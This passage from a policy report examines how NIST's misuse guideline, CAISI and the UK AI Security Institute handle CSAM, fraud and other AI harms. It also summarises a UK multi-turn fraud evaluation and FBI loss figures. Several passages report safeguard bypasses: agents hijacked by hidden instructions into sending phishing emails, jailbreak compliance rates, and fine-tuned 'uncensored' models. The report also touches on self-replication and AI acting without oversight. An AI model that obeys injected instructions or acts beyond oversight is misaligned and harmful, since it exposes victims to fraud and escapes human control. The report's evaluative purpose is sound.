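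The executive order dealt with CSAM in a different section, on synthetic content, which directed the Commerce Department to identify ways to prevent generative AI from producing CSAM or NCII of real people. NIST responded with a separate report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which discusses filters for training data, requests and outputs, and the use of hashes to recognise confirmed images. A developer who reads only the misuse guideline will therefore miss most of NIST's work on CSAM.

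### Seven objectives for a developer

The guideline sets out seven objectives, which cover a model from planning to public use. Under the first, *identify potential misuse risk*, a developer looks at what people have done with similar models on the market, which the institute calls proxy models. The developer then writes threat profiles, each describing a kind of offender, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, and the tasks the model would help with. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

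The second objective is to *plan to manage misuse risk* by matching safeguards to expected capabilities and setting aside staff and time. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked each company to define a level of misuse risk that it would not accept. The second draft refers instead to the company's risk tolerances, which may reflect its legal obligations. No amount of CSAM is legal, but a company still has to decide what failure rate in its filters would make it delay a release.

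The third objective, *protect the model from unauthorized access*, applies only to models whose theft would matter, such as a language model with dangerous knowledge of biology. It does nothing about open-weight image generators, whose parameters are already public.

Under the fourth objective, *measure misuse risk*, developers test what a model can do and have red teams try to get past its safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that imitating offenders realistically may be too dangerous or unethical, and gives generating NCII as an example. It also advises companies to reduce legal obstacles for red teams, for instance by waiving their terms of service. However, companies cannot waive the criminal law on CSAM, and the United States has no safe harbour for people who test whether models can produce it.

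The fifth objective is to *mitigate misuse risk before deployments*. The developer puts safeguards in place, checks that they work, and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is too high, the developer changes or delays the release. Because offenders keep learning after a model comes out, the institute suggests a margin of safety, and a wider one where a harm is more severe or less certain. Severity is a reason for a wider margin for both harms, and uncertainty is a further reason for biological weapons, whose likelihood is so hard to estimate.

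The last two objectives concern the period after release. To *monitor and respond to misuse*, a developer watches for abuse while protecting users' privacy, prepares for incidents, and rewards people who report faults. To *disclose misuse risk management practices*, it publishes its test methods and results and shares verified reports of misuse with other developers and incident databases. The second draft also has recommendations for other businesses. For example, websites that host models can forbid harmful uses in their terms of service and look for evidence of such uses. This may be the most useful addition for CSAM, because hosting sites distribute many of the small image models whose developers the guideline does not address.

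### Where the detail went

The seven objectives are general enough to fit almost any misuse. Detailed advice appears only in two appendices to the second draft, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyber misuse. The table shows how the draft treats each harm.

| Harm | Named in the introduction or scope | Example for threat profiles | Own appendix | Main mentions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
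| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | 16 pages | Testing, safeguards, suppliers |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | None | Few |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | 12 pages | Testing, safeguards, staged release |
| CSAM | Yes | No | None | A filter for training data, one indirect test |
| NCII | Yes | No | None | The same filter, the ethics of testing |
| Fraud | No | No | None | One line on cooperation, phishing in the cyber appendix |

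In the first draft, the institute told developers to consider known misuse risks when writing their threat profiles, and its examples included CSAM and NCII as well as weapons and cyber operations. The matching advice in the second draft gives only weapons and cyberattacks as examples. The change is small, and the list was never meant to be complete, but the guideline no longer names CSAM at the step where developers decide what to test for.

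After defining its scope, the second draft names CSAM only in a list of possible safeguards, where the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers filter known CSAM and NCII images out of their training data. The institute cites a 2023 Stanford study, led by David Thiel, on abuse material in the data used to train image generators. In a table of test methods, the institute also addresses CSAM without using the term, suggesting that a model's ability to make explicit videos of adults can be partial evidence that it can make them of minors.

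The institute classes this as a test of similar capabilities and cautions that such evidence is weaker the less similar the two tasks are. Also, if a developer permits sexual content involving adults but blocks anything involving children, a test on adult content would not show how well the block works. The strength of that block may matter more than the underlying capability to a company deciding whether its product is safe to release.

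The institute could offer much more in the biological appendix, on a subject it knew well. It distinguishes an organised group, a trained scientist acting alone and a lone actor with little expertise, and asks which technical, practical or psychological barriers a model might lower for each. It compares four ways of testing: sets of questions, practical tasks, expert assessment, and "uplift" studies that measure how much better people do with the model than without it. The appendix ends with a table of seven kinds of task, sorted by how far legitimate science depends on them.

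Some of this would carry over to CSAM, and deciding what to forbid would be easier. The hardest problem in the biological appendix is that terrorists and vaccine researchers often need the same knowledge. Sexual images of children have no legitimate use, so a developer can forbid them entirely without verifying who is asking. Testing would be harder, because testers of image models have no lawful substitute as close to the real thing as the harmless viruses that biologists can use in place of dangerous ones.

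The lack of a CSAM appendix does not prove that the institute thought the subject unimportant, since nuclear weapons have no appendix either. The institute's staff wrote at length about the biological and cyber capabilities they had already tested in models, and they had not tested models for CSAM. In the biological appendix, they cite pilot studies with the British institute in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they had access to software tools.

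Fraud is a partial exception. The guideline mentions AI-enabled fraud only once, when it suggests that companies work together against it, but its cyber appendix covers phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to obtain money or passwords. The method that the U.S. AI Safety Institute offers there would also suit other kinds of fraud. A developer starts from the losses that a type of crime already causes and estimates how much a model would increase them. If criminals automate work that takes up 20% of the time an attack requires, they can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks in the same time. For a type of fraud that costs $100 million a year, the added risk would be $25 million. The institute notes that the true figure could be lower, because criminals attack the easiest targets first, or higher, because cheaper crime attracts more criminals.

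### The marginal-risk test applied to an image generator

In the second draft, the institute limited the whole guideline to marginal risk, so a developer has to compare its model with the tools offenders already have, including other AI models. The developer also considers whether the new model would make the crime cheaper, more frequent or more effective, how many people might want to commit it, and what obstacles they already face.

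This invented example applies the test to a large image generator that meets the definition. Suppose that offenders use existing tools to make 10,000 abuse images a year. A company releases its generator, and in the next year offenders use it to make 4,000 images, 3,500 of which they would otherwise have made with older tools. The yearly total rises to 10,500, so the marginal risk is 500 images, although police could trace 4,000 to the company's product.

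This reasoning is sound for one company's decision, since withholding the product would have prevented only 500 images. It works less well for an industry, because every company can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total grows substantially. If ten companies release new generators one after another, and each adds 5% to the existing total, the yearly number of images grows from 10,000 to about 16,300, an increase of 63%.

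The result also depends on whether the developer counts images or children. Offenders often make many images of the same child, so the original 10,000 images might show 1,000 children. The 500 additional images might each show a different child, if the people making them are pupils who would never have installed an image model on their own computers but will use a simple app on classmates. In that case, the new generator adds 5% to the number of images but 50% to the number of children. A careful developer should notice this when answering the institute's questions about cost and the number of potential offenders, but the guideline does not require it to count children.

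| Measure (all figures invented) | Before release | After release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images a year | 10,000 | 10,500 | 5% |
| Children shown | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50% |

A real developer would struggle to fill in such a table, because nobody can observe how many images an offender would have made with a different tool. There have been so few biological attacks that almost any help from a model counts as an addition to the baseline. For CSAM, the marginal risk of each new tool seems smaller as such tools become more widely available. A test designed to prevent exaggerated fears about biology can therefore make CSAM, an established harm, seem less urgent as it spreads.

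Under criminal law, an abuse image is illegal whether or not the offender could have made it with another program. Developers that use marginal risk to prioritize harms would therefore need a separate minimum standard for output that is always illegal, and the guideline does not set one.

### What the commenters wanted

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST. Several published responses took different positions on its scope.

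In comments that share the guideline's title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues wanted a clearer definition of a dual-use foundation model. All five worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI but wrote in their own names. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models whose size and training met the first parts of the definition, or about 120 without narrowly specialised ones. They thought that few of these models, if any, posed serious risks at the time, and worried that vague wording would make companies too cautious.

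They proposed that NIST name some models that were probably covered, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some that probably were not. They gave an image-only model as an example of the second kind, because people cannot apply it in a wide range of contexts. This is a fair reading of the executive order, but it would have left CSAM in the guideline while confirming that the guideline did not cover many of the models offenders use.

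Schuett and colleagues were more flexible about biology, suggesting that parts of the guidance might suit biological design tools, specialised models that help scientists design proteins and other molecules, even where these did not meet the definition. There is a similar case for covering image generators, which are also narrow but open to serious misuse. Covering only the biological tools because they might contribute to mass casualties would mean choosing models by the scale of the possible harm, whereas the institute had put CSAM in scope without requiring mass casualties.

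The institute did not adopt the proposed exclusion, so developers of image-only models had to work out from the definition whether the guideline applied to them.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) objected to a different omission and urged the institute to add bias and discrimination to the guideline, arguing that these are misuse risks too. An attacker could, for example, destabilise a market by deliberately introducing a bias into a model that banks use. EPIC also thought that a single approach to all AI risks would be more efficient than special practices for misuse.

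The banking example involves an attacker, so it already counts as deliberate misuse, and a developer could write a threat profile for it. But much discrimination by AI systems does harm without anyone misusing them, as when a lender's model turns down qualified applicants. EPIC's argument shows that bias can be a means of misuse, but not that a guideline on misuse should cover every kind of bias.

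The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a group that works on civil liberties online, accepted the guideline's limited scope in its response to the second draft. It thought covering every risk in one document was impractical, and was glad that the institute had made the scope explicit. It also pointed out that planning ahead, testing before release and monitoring afterwards help with many risks that the guideline leaves out. Like the proposals for company-wide audits, this supports the case for common procedures without a common list of risks.

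CDT also wanted developers to consult social scientists on which types of CSAM and NCII are most common and how people make and spread them, because technical staff may know what a model can do without knowing how offenders behave. In the invented example above, developers would learn from social scientists that the new offenders were pupils and classmates.

Its advice on privacy is harder to apply to CSAM. CDT recommended monitoring methods that show a developer only anonymous, combined data about how people use a model. Those methods can reveal that requests for illegal images are rising but cannot identify the user responsible, so they are poorly suited to a company's legal duty to report abuse material. Developers may therefore need a separate method for handling individual offences.

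### Twelve risks with no ranking

NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) came out in the same month as the first draft and lists its twelve risks in alphabetical order. Besides information about weapons, they include privacy, environmental damage, harmful bias, intellectual property, and false statements that a model presents confidently. CSAM and NCII come under "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", while fraud has no heading of its own.

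The Profile applies to generative AI in general, with no minimum number of parameters, so it covers the small image generators that the misuse guideline excludes and is more inclusive on CSAM. It suggests just over 200 actions, including using content filters against CSAM and NCII, and suits companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

The Profile covers many risks but doesn't rank them, so it doesn't help a company with a small safety team decide whether to work first on biological weapons, energy use or copyright. The misuse guideline is narrower but more useful on the two subjects it covers in depth. Neither document combines the Profile's coverage of image models with the detailed advice on testing that the misuse guideline gives for biology.

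The breadth of NIST's framework also made it a political target. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, the general document that the Profile builds on. The plan did not recommend removing child protection. It also recommended further work on detecting deepfakes in legal evidence, which could help courts when a defendant claims that a genuine abuse image is synthetic.

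### From safety institute to standards centre

The second draft lost its main political support five days after consultation on it opened on 15 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order was the source of the guideline's definition and one of its mandates. NIST could have continued under the National AI Initiative Act, which the institute also cited. The consultation closed on 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in an online tracker of technology policy, lists that as the latest step and gives the status as "processing consultation".

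In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, he directed CAISI to test AI systems for national security risks through voluntary agreements with companies, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies.

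CSAM is among the most demonstrable AI harms, but the announcement did not mention it. In this context the phrase seems to separate risks that evaluators can measure in a model from more speculative ones, and the examples all concern national security. CAISI thus kept the two subjects of the guideline's appendices among its stated priorities but left out CSAM, which the guideline had only mentioned.

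The published tests follow the same pattern. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and looked at biology, cyber operations and software development. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on performance, cost, security and political censorship. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

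Part of that evaluation was closely related to fraud. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions could hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, and some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails in a simulated environment. The test measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent, but not what a fraud regulator would want to know, such as how many people the emails would deceive or how much money those people would lose.

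CAISI's budget limits how far it could widen its work. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for 2026. A House bill of June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Even $20 million is far less than the £100 million or more a year that an established safety regulator typically costs, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. With a budget of this size, a programme on CSAM would compete for money with work on biology and cyberattacks unless Congress funded it separately.

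### Two bills on abuse material

Two Senate bills would give NIST specific work on CSAM. They cover different stages of a model's life cycle, and neither depends on the revoked order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act (S. 2381) in July 2025. It would direct NIST to write voluntary best practices for finding and removing CSAM from the image collections used to train AI, and give limited protection from liability to developers that take these steps. It would also support research into better detection methods. The bill would expand on the misuse guideline, which has only a one-line suggestion on this subject.

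The protection from liability matters because a developer that finds illegal images in its data could fear legal trouble for having held them, but could claim ignorance if it never searched. Amazon's reports to NCMEC for 2025 show how much a search can find. Removing the images also spares the victims from having them used again. But users might still be able to make new abuse material with a model trained on clean data, so the measure would not replace testing.

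The SAFE AI Act (S. 5057) concerns finished models. It would involve NIST in benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and would use government purchasing to encourage companies to meet them. CSAM is already a listed harm, and this would be a step towards testing models for it. The standard would be voluntary, but companies that want federal contracts would have a reason to follow it.

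That incentive would be strongest for large companies with products to sell to the government and would do little to influence an anonymous developer who publishes an image model for free. Testing against the benchmark would also have to be lawful, which would require either indirect tests like those in the misuse guideline or a legal exemption for testers. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed both houses by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

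## The UK institute's change from safety to security

In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute and listed both CSAM and fraud among the crimes it would study. The announcement that renamed the American institute in June 2025 did not mention CSAM.

### What the government kept and what it dropped

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, wanted it to study every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted these words when a later government changed the institute's direction.

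On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives four examples of the risks the institute would study: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud and commit child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

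The government also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team would study, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added an instruction for the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". This matters for CSAM because many of the image generators that offenders use are open-weight.

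Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the four subjects as priorities the team had "always focussed on". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, a spokesperson for the technology department said that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

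The institute's publications support what the government said about bias but not what it said about crime. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its blog posts, has 25 entries dated between February 2024 and the renaming. Judging by their titles and summaries, none is mainly about bias, fraud or child sexual abuse. Most are about partnerships, tests of models' scientific, cyber and agent skills, or methods for such tests. Sunak's list had included bias, but the institute had not published much on it. Fraud and CSAM were largely new priorities, unlike weapons and cyberattacks.

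### A line drawn at crime

The Center for AI Policy noticed that the four named harms all have "a clear perpetrator". A terrorist, hacker, fraudster or abuser uses AI to commit a crime, whereas a biased model may discriminate without anyone intending it. This distinction explains why the institute's remit still includes CSAM but no longer includes most discrimination.

The institute's remit seems to depend on whether an act is a crime, not only on whether it is deliberate. An employer who deliberately used an AI system to reject applicants of one ethnic group would break British law, but the victims would normally bring a civil claim, and the police would not investigate. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the institute would study such a case.

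One argument for this is that Parliament has already decided which acts are crimes, so the institute's scientists do not have to. Kyle told Parliament that their work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". People dispute what counts, and the answer can differ from one use of a model to another. Researchers do not have to settle a comparable dispute before studying how to prevent CSAM.

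But the line does not describe everything the institute does. In the letter, Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and that the government could not afford to ignore them. Loss of control has no human criminal, yet it stayed in. The institute confirmed this in May 2025 in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which sets out six risk domains:

- cyber misuse
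- dual-use science, meaning research skills that could also help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

The last three areas include harms that don't involve a criminal. Under autonomous systems, the institute studies AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Its work on human influence includes the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. Societal resilience, which it called a new activity for 2025, covers over-reliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and dangers to health from unreliable outputs. The institute's scope therefore included accidents again, three months after an announcement that had seemed to leave them out. It planned to study them mainly by tracking how people and organisations use AI, through data, interviews and field observations.

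| Harm | Does it have a criminal perpetrator? | February 2025 announcement | May 2025 research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Named | Under dual-use science |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Named | Own domain |
| Fraud | Yes | Named | Under criminal misuse |
| CSAM | Yes | Named | An "emerging area" outside the six domains |
| Loss of control | No | Not named | Own domain, plus research on solutions |
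| Accidents and unreliable outputs | Usually not | Not named | Under societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | Usually not | Ruled out | Not among the domains |

The AI Security Institute's criteria explain its choice of risks better than whether a criminal is involved. The institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on it. Loss of control fits all three. CSAM is severe and widespread, and the government has a special role because only the state can permit direct testing. CSAM fits the second criterion less well, since much of it comes from image generators that are not frontier models. This may be why the institute treated it as an emerging area, even though ministers had named it alongside biological weapons.

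None of the three criteria clearly excludes discrimination. A biased system can harm very many people if a government or major bank uses it.

Loss of control has since become the most prominent part of the institute's advice. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that this was highly uncertain. The transcript *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records Burnham reading this to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

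Burnham responded by proposing four international guardrails, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). They concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as "a force for good". The fourth includes keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors", which could cover fraudsters and abusers, but the announcement doesn't mention fraud or CSAM. It has several paragraphs on cyberattacks, including a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

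### Objections to the new remit

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had argued for a broad idea of safety, objected to the removal of bias from the UK institute's remit. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told The Independent that the government had previously promised to tackle a range of social harms through the UK institute, and that it was unclear whether there was still a plan to address them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

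Kyle's letter answered part of this. He wrote that the technology department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely. But he did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias before release, and few other public bodies have the AI Security Institute's access to those models. The transfer probably made such testing less likely, though it may have changed little in practice, because the institute had published little on bias before.

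Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "downgrade of ethical considerations" and argued that security and transparency support each other. He said that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

Training data is also a security matter, since it can contain abuse images, as Amazon found in its own collections. The institute therefore still has to consider what is in the data if it wants to prevent CSAM. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (December 2025) lists the reliable detection of abuse images in training data as an unsolved problem. The narrower remit excludes examining the data for other reasons, such as whether it represents people fairly.

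The Center for AI Policy was more concerned about malfunction than bias. It compared focusing on misuse to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether it is safe. An AI system that fails while running a water supply, an electricity grid or a financial market could do enormous damage without an attacker.

The Center published this on the day of the renaming, before Kyle's letter and the research agenda. Its fear has not come true for loss of control, on which the institute has published more than on any other risk. The fear is more justified for ordinary malfunctions, because the agenda has only a few lines on them and the institute has published little about them since.

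### What the criminal misuse team does

The research agenda describes one of the team's early tests. The institute and its government partners wrote requests for technical help with various crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing. Some requests were openly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. Researchers reworded or repeated the requests to make a larger set, gave them to a range of models, and had another language model grade each reply as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. Many substantial answers would suggest that a model's developer had not trained it well enough to refuse.

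The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the test used only text, allowed only a single exchange, and measured only whether a model complied. Compliance does not measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, and a criminal who is refused may succeed by asking differently. The institute planned further studies comparing models' help with what people could find on the internet, and tests of sound, images and video.

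The institute's other work was more developed than its work on criminal misuse, though some gap was to be expected because the criminal misuse team was new. By then the institute had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, and specialist teams that probed models for skills the automated tests missed. Its benchmark on self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, had 50 tasks.

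In July 2025, the AI Security Institute was still recruiting for its work on criminal uses of AI. Its post *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertised for a lead, a research scientist and an engineer, and described a three-part method. Staff first model how criminals might use AI and at which stages it would help them most. They then run evaluations, study anonymised records of how people use AI, and have experts on serious crime play the part of offenders. Finally, they look for changes to models, or to the way companies offer them, that would reduce the danger.

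The team also planned to examine consumer apps built on AI models, including apps for generating and editing content. This could help counter sexual deepfakes, since an app may lack the original model's safeguards.

On CSAM, the institute has so far offered more guidance than measurements. It has mapped how offenders create and exchange the material, published a safety protocol with Thorn, and helped shape a law on testing. It cannot make developers follow its guidance. When asked about making recommendations on CSAM mandatory for all AI developers, a minister pointed instead to existing criminal law, the Online Safety Act and a bill then before Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

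### What the institute has published

The AI Security Institute published 72 blog posts between 11 March 2025 and 26 October 2026. The table sorts by main subject both these posts and the 25 charts in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its first public overview of two years of testing. The sorting takes some judgement.

| Main subject | Blog posts | Charts in the trends report |
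|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, alignment and control | 17 | 3 |
| Cyber capabilities and defence | 8 | 4 |
| Human influence and effects on society | 8 | 6 |
| Safeguards and open-weight risks | 6 | 3 |
| Criminal misuse, including fraud and CSAM | 3 | 0 |
| Chemistry and biology | 2 | 5 |
| Methods, software, partnerships and general news | 28 | 4 |

Three posts concern criminal misuse, about 4% of all the posts and 7% of the 44 on a particular risk. Only one, on fraud and cybercrime, presents a way of measuring what models can do for criminals. The other two are the July 2025 plan and the account of the work on CSAM. A more generous count would add a joint exercise with other countries that partly concerned fraud and a partnership with the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, for a total of five.

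Blog posts vary in substance, since one may announce a meeting and another may summarise a year's research. The trends report is better evidence of what the institute thought the public should know. It draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems and has sections on biology and chemistry, cyber skills, safeguards, loss of control and society, but none on criminal misuse. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), lists ten achievements from its first year under its new name. None is about fraud or CSAM, although the protocol with Thorn had come out five days earlier.

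Much of the institute's published work is about harms without a criminal perpetrator. It studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people on political issues, and how users of companion chatbots react when the service fails. One persuasion study had more than 76,000 participants. These three topics are closer to the "social harms" in Sunak's founding remit than to the crimes in Kyle's announcement.

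One finding in the trends report bears on common crimes. The AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required varied greatly. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes with one leading model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards outside biology were often much easier to get past. The institute attributed the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A model with strong protections against biological misuse is therefore not necessarily well protected against fraud.

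The institute also suggested that companies may find it easier to block a type of misuse with few legitimate applications. If so, CSAM should be among the easiest things to block on a hosted service, but the trends report includes no test of this.

### Staff, money and unpublished work

Published figures do not show how many people work on each subject. The UK AI Security Institute's website lists "over 30 technical staff", but the institute had already reported a team of that size in May 2024 and has grown since. It calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

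In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test AI systems and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The security part of the same package includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects, but no separate sum for fraud or CSAM. The Prime Minister's Office has also cited £500 million from the Budget, but that includes cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not the institute's budget.

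Research grants give a rough idea of the institute's priorities. The Alignment Project, through which the institute and its partners pay for outside research on making AI systems do what people intend, had £27 million by February 2026. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a separate £5 million fund for several security subjects, including misuse. Even if all £5 million had gone to work on crime, it would have been less than a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. But some of the £27 million came from partners, so the comparison does not show how the institute divided its own money.

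Much of the AI Security Institute's work never becomes public. The institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It left the details of its dual-use science work out of its research agenda, and it withholds its methods for high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Its blog therefore understates its work on biology. Only two posts cover the subject, but Beaumont reports that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025 alone.

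The same may be true of criminal misuse. The institute could give the Home Office or a developer evidence that a model helps fraudsters without publicly identifying the model. An outsider cannot distinguish a busy team that keeps its results private from a small team with few results. The institute could show which it has by publishing its staff numbers or spending for each risk domain, without revealing its methods.

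Until the law changed, nobody in Britain could lawfully test whether a model would produce CSAM, so the lack of published results from that period is not evidence that the institute neglected the subject.

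## What the UK institute measured about fraud

Testing models for fraud raised no comparable legal problem. On 27 February 2026 the institute announced that text-based AI models offered fraudsters little practical help, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). It had run more than 20,000 tests on 14 language models. Its researchers describe the method and results in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026).

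### How the test worked

The researchers chose three crimes: romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. In a romance scam, the offender pretends to love the victim to get money. In CEO impersonation, someone poses as the head of a company to deceive its staff, usually into making a payment. The requests about identity theft were more technical.

The institute tested models with conversations in which a would-be offender asks for help with successive stages of a crime, from planning it to repeating it on a larger scale, whereas most earlier tests of misuse gave a model a single request. Police and policy experts checked that the requests resembled those of real offenders. The offender was an unskilled individual, a technically skilled one or an organised group. The researchers also varied the wording so that some requests were openly criminal and others looked innocent on their own.

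An automated grader then gave each answer two scores on six-point scales. "Actionability" measured whether a fraudster could use the answer as it stood, and "information access" measured whether it brought together information better than a basic web search would. Refusals received the lowest score, and vague answers that offered nothing beyond what a basic search would find also scored low. High-scoring answers looked ready to use or showed specialist knowledge.

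| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Low (a refusal, or no better than a basic search) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| In between | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| High (apparently ready to use, or specialised) | 5.6% | 7.5% |

About a third of the answers seemed to give better information than a basic web search, but far fewer contained material that a criminal could use directly. The information scores are also less reliable than the actionability scores, because they depend on experts' sense of what a search would find and because the automated grader agreed less closely with human graders on them. Nobody searched the web for the same material, so the test does not measure marginal risk.

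The results could understate the help a determined offender would get, because the researchers tried only simple ways around the models' safeguards. They also tested only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images or video. A bank can therefore learn little from a low score about cloned voices or faked video calls.

### Safety training and capability

The AI Security Institute's web summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk". Safety alignment here mainly means training a model to refuse harmful requests. The evidence comes largely from two "uncensored" open-weight models, which had lost their safeguards through further training. When requests looked innocent, one of them, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had the highest estimated average score for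 actionability of the 14 models, at 3.26. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest, at 1.45.

The Llama model that gave fraudsters the most usable help has only 8 billion parameters, too few for the American guideline on misuse to cover it.

The paper supports a more cautious conclusion than the summary does. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher, but the researchers write only that safety training "may" explain the differences. They did not test the original version of either uncensored model, so they could not isolate the effect of removing the safeguards. Capability may also matter, because among the six models that can reason at length before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more helpful answers.

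The wording of requests also had a large effect. Innocent-looking requests raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. For information access, wording made about as much difference as the choice of model. The type of offender made very little difference.

According to the summary, the usable answers came "almost entirely" from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The researchers ran the 14 models in 30 settings, mostly to vary the amount of reasoning, and the two uncensored models took up two of these. If every setting produced the same number of answers, those two models gave 6.7% of the total, too few to account for all of the 7.5% that scored high for information access. Some of the rest may have come from ordinary open-weight models. But the highest average for information access, 3.11, belonged to Mistral Medium 2505,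 from the French company Mistral, which the researchers did not class as uncensored.

### How much fraud official figures attribute to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records about 1 million complaints in 2025 and losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted that this was the first of the annual reports to give a figure for AI-related losses. These came to $893 million from 22,364 complaints, or 4.3% of all losses.

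The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. This is a weak test of whether a criminal used AI. A victim who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages will not mention it, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The definition could also include people who lost money on a bogus AI company, even if the fraudster did not use AI. Nobody knows whether the missed cases outweigh the wrongly included ones, so the total could be too low or too high.

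The AI-related losses are also concentrated in a crime that the British test did not cover.

| Type of crime, United States, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share | Covered by the British test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | No |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | In part, as CEO impersonation |
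| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | Romance scams only |
| Identity theft | $186 million | $1.6 million | 0.9% | Yes |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. The three categories closest to the British scenarios make up about 6%.

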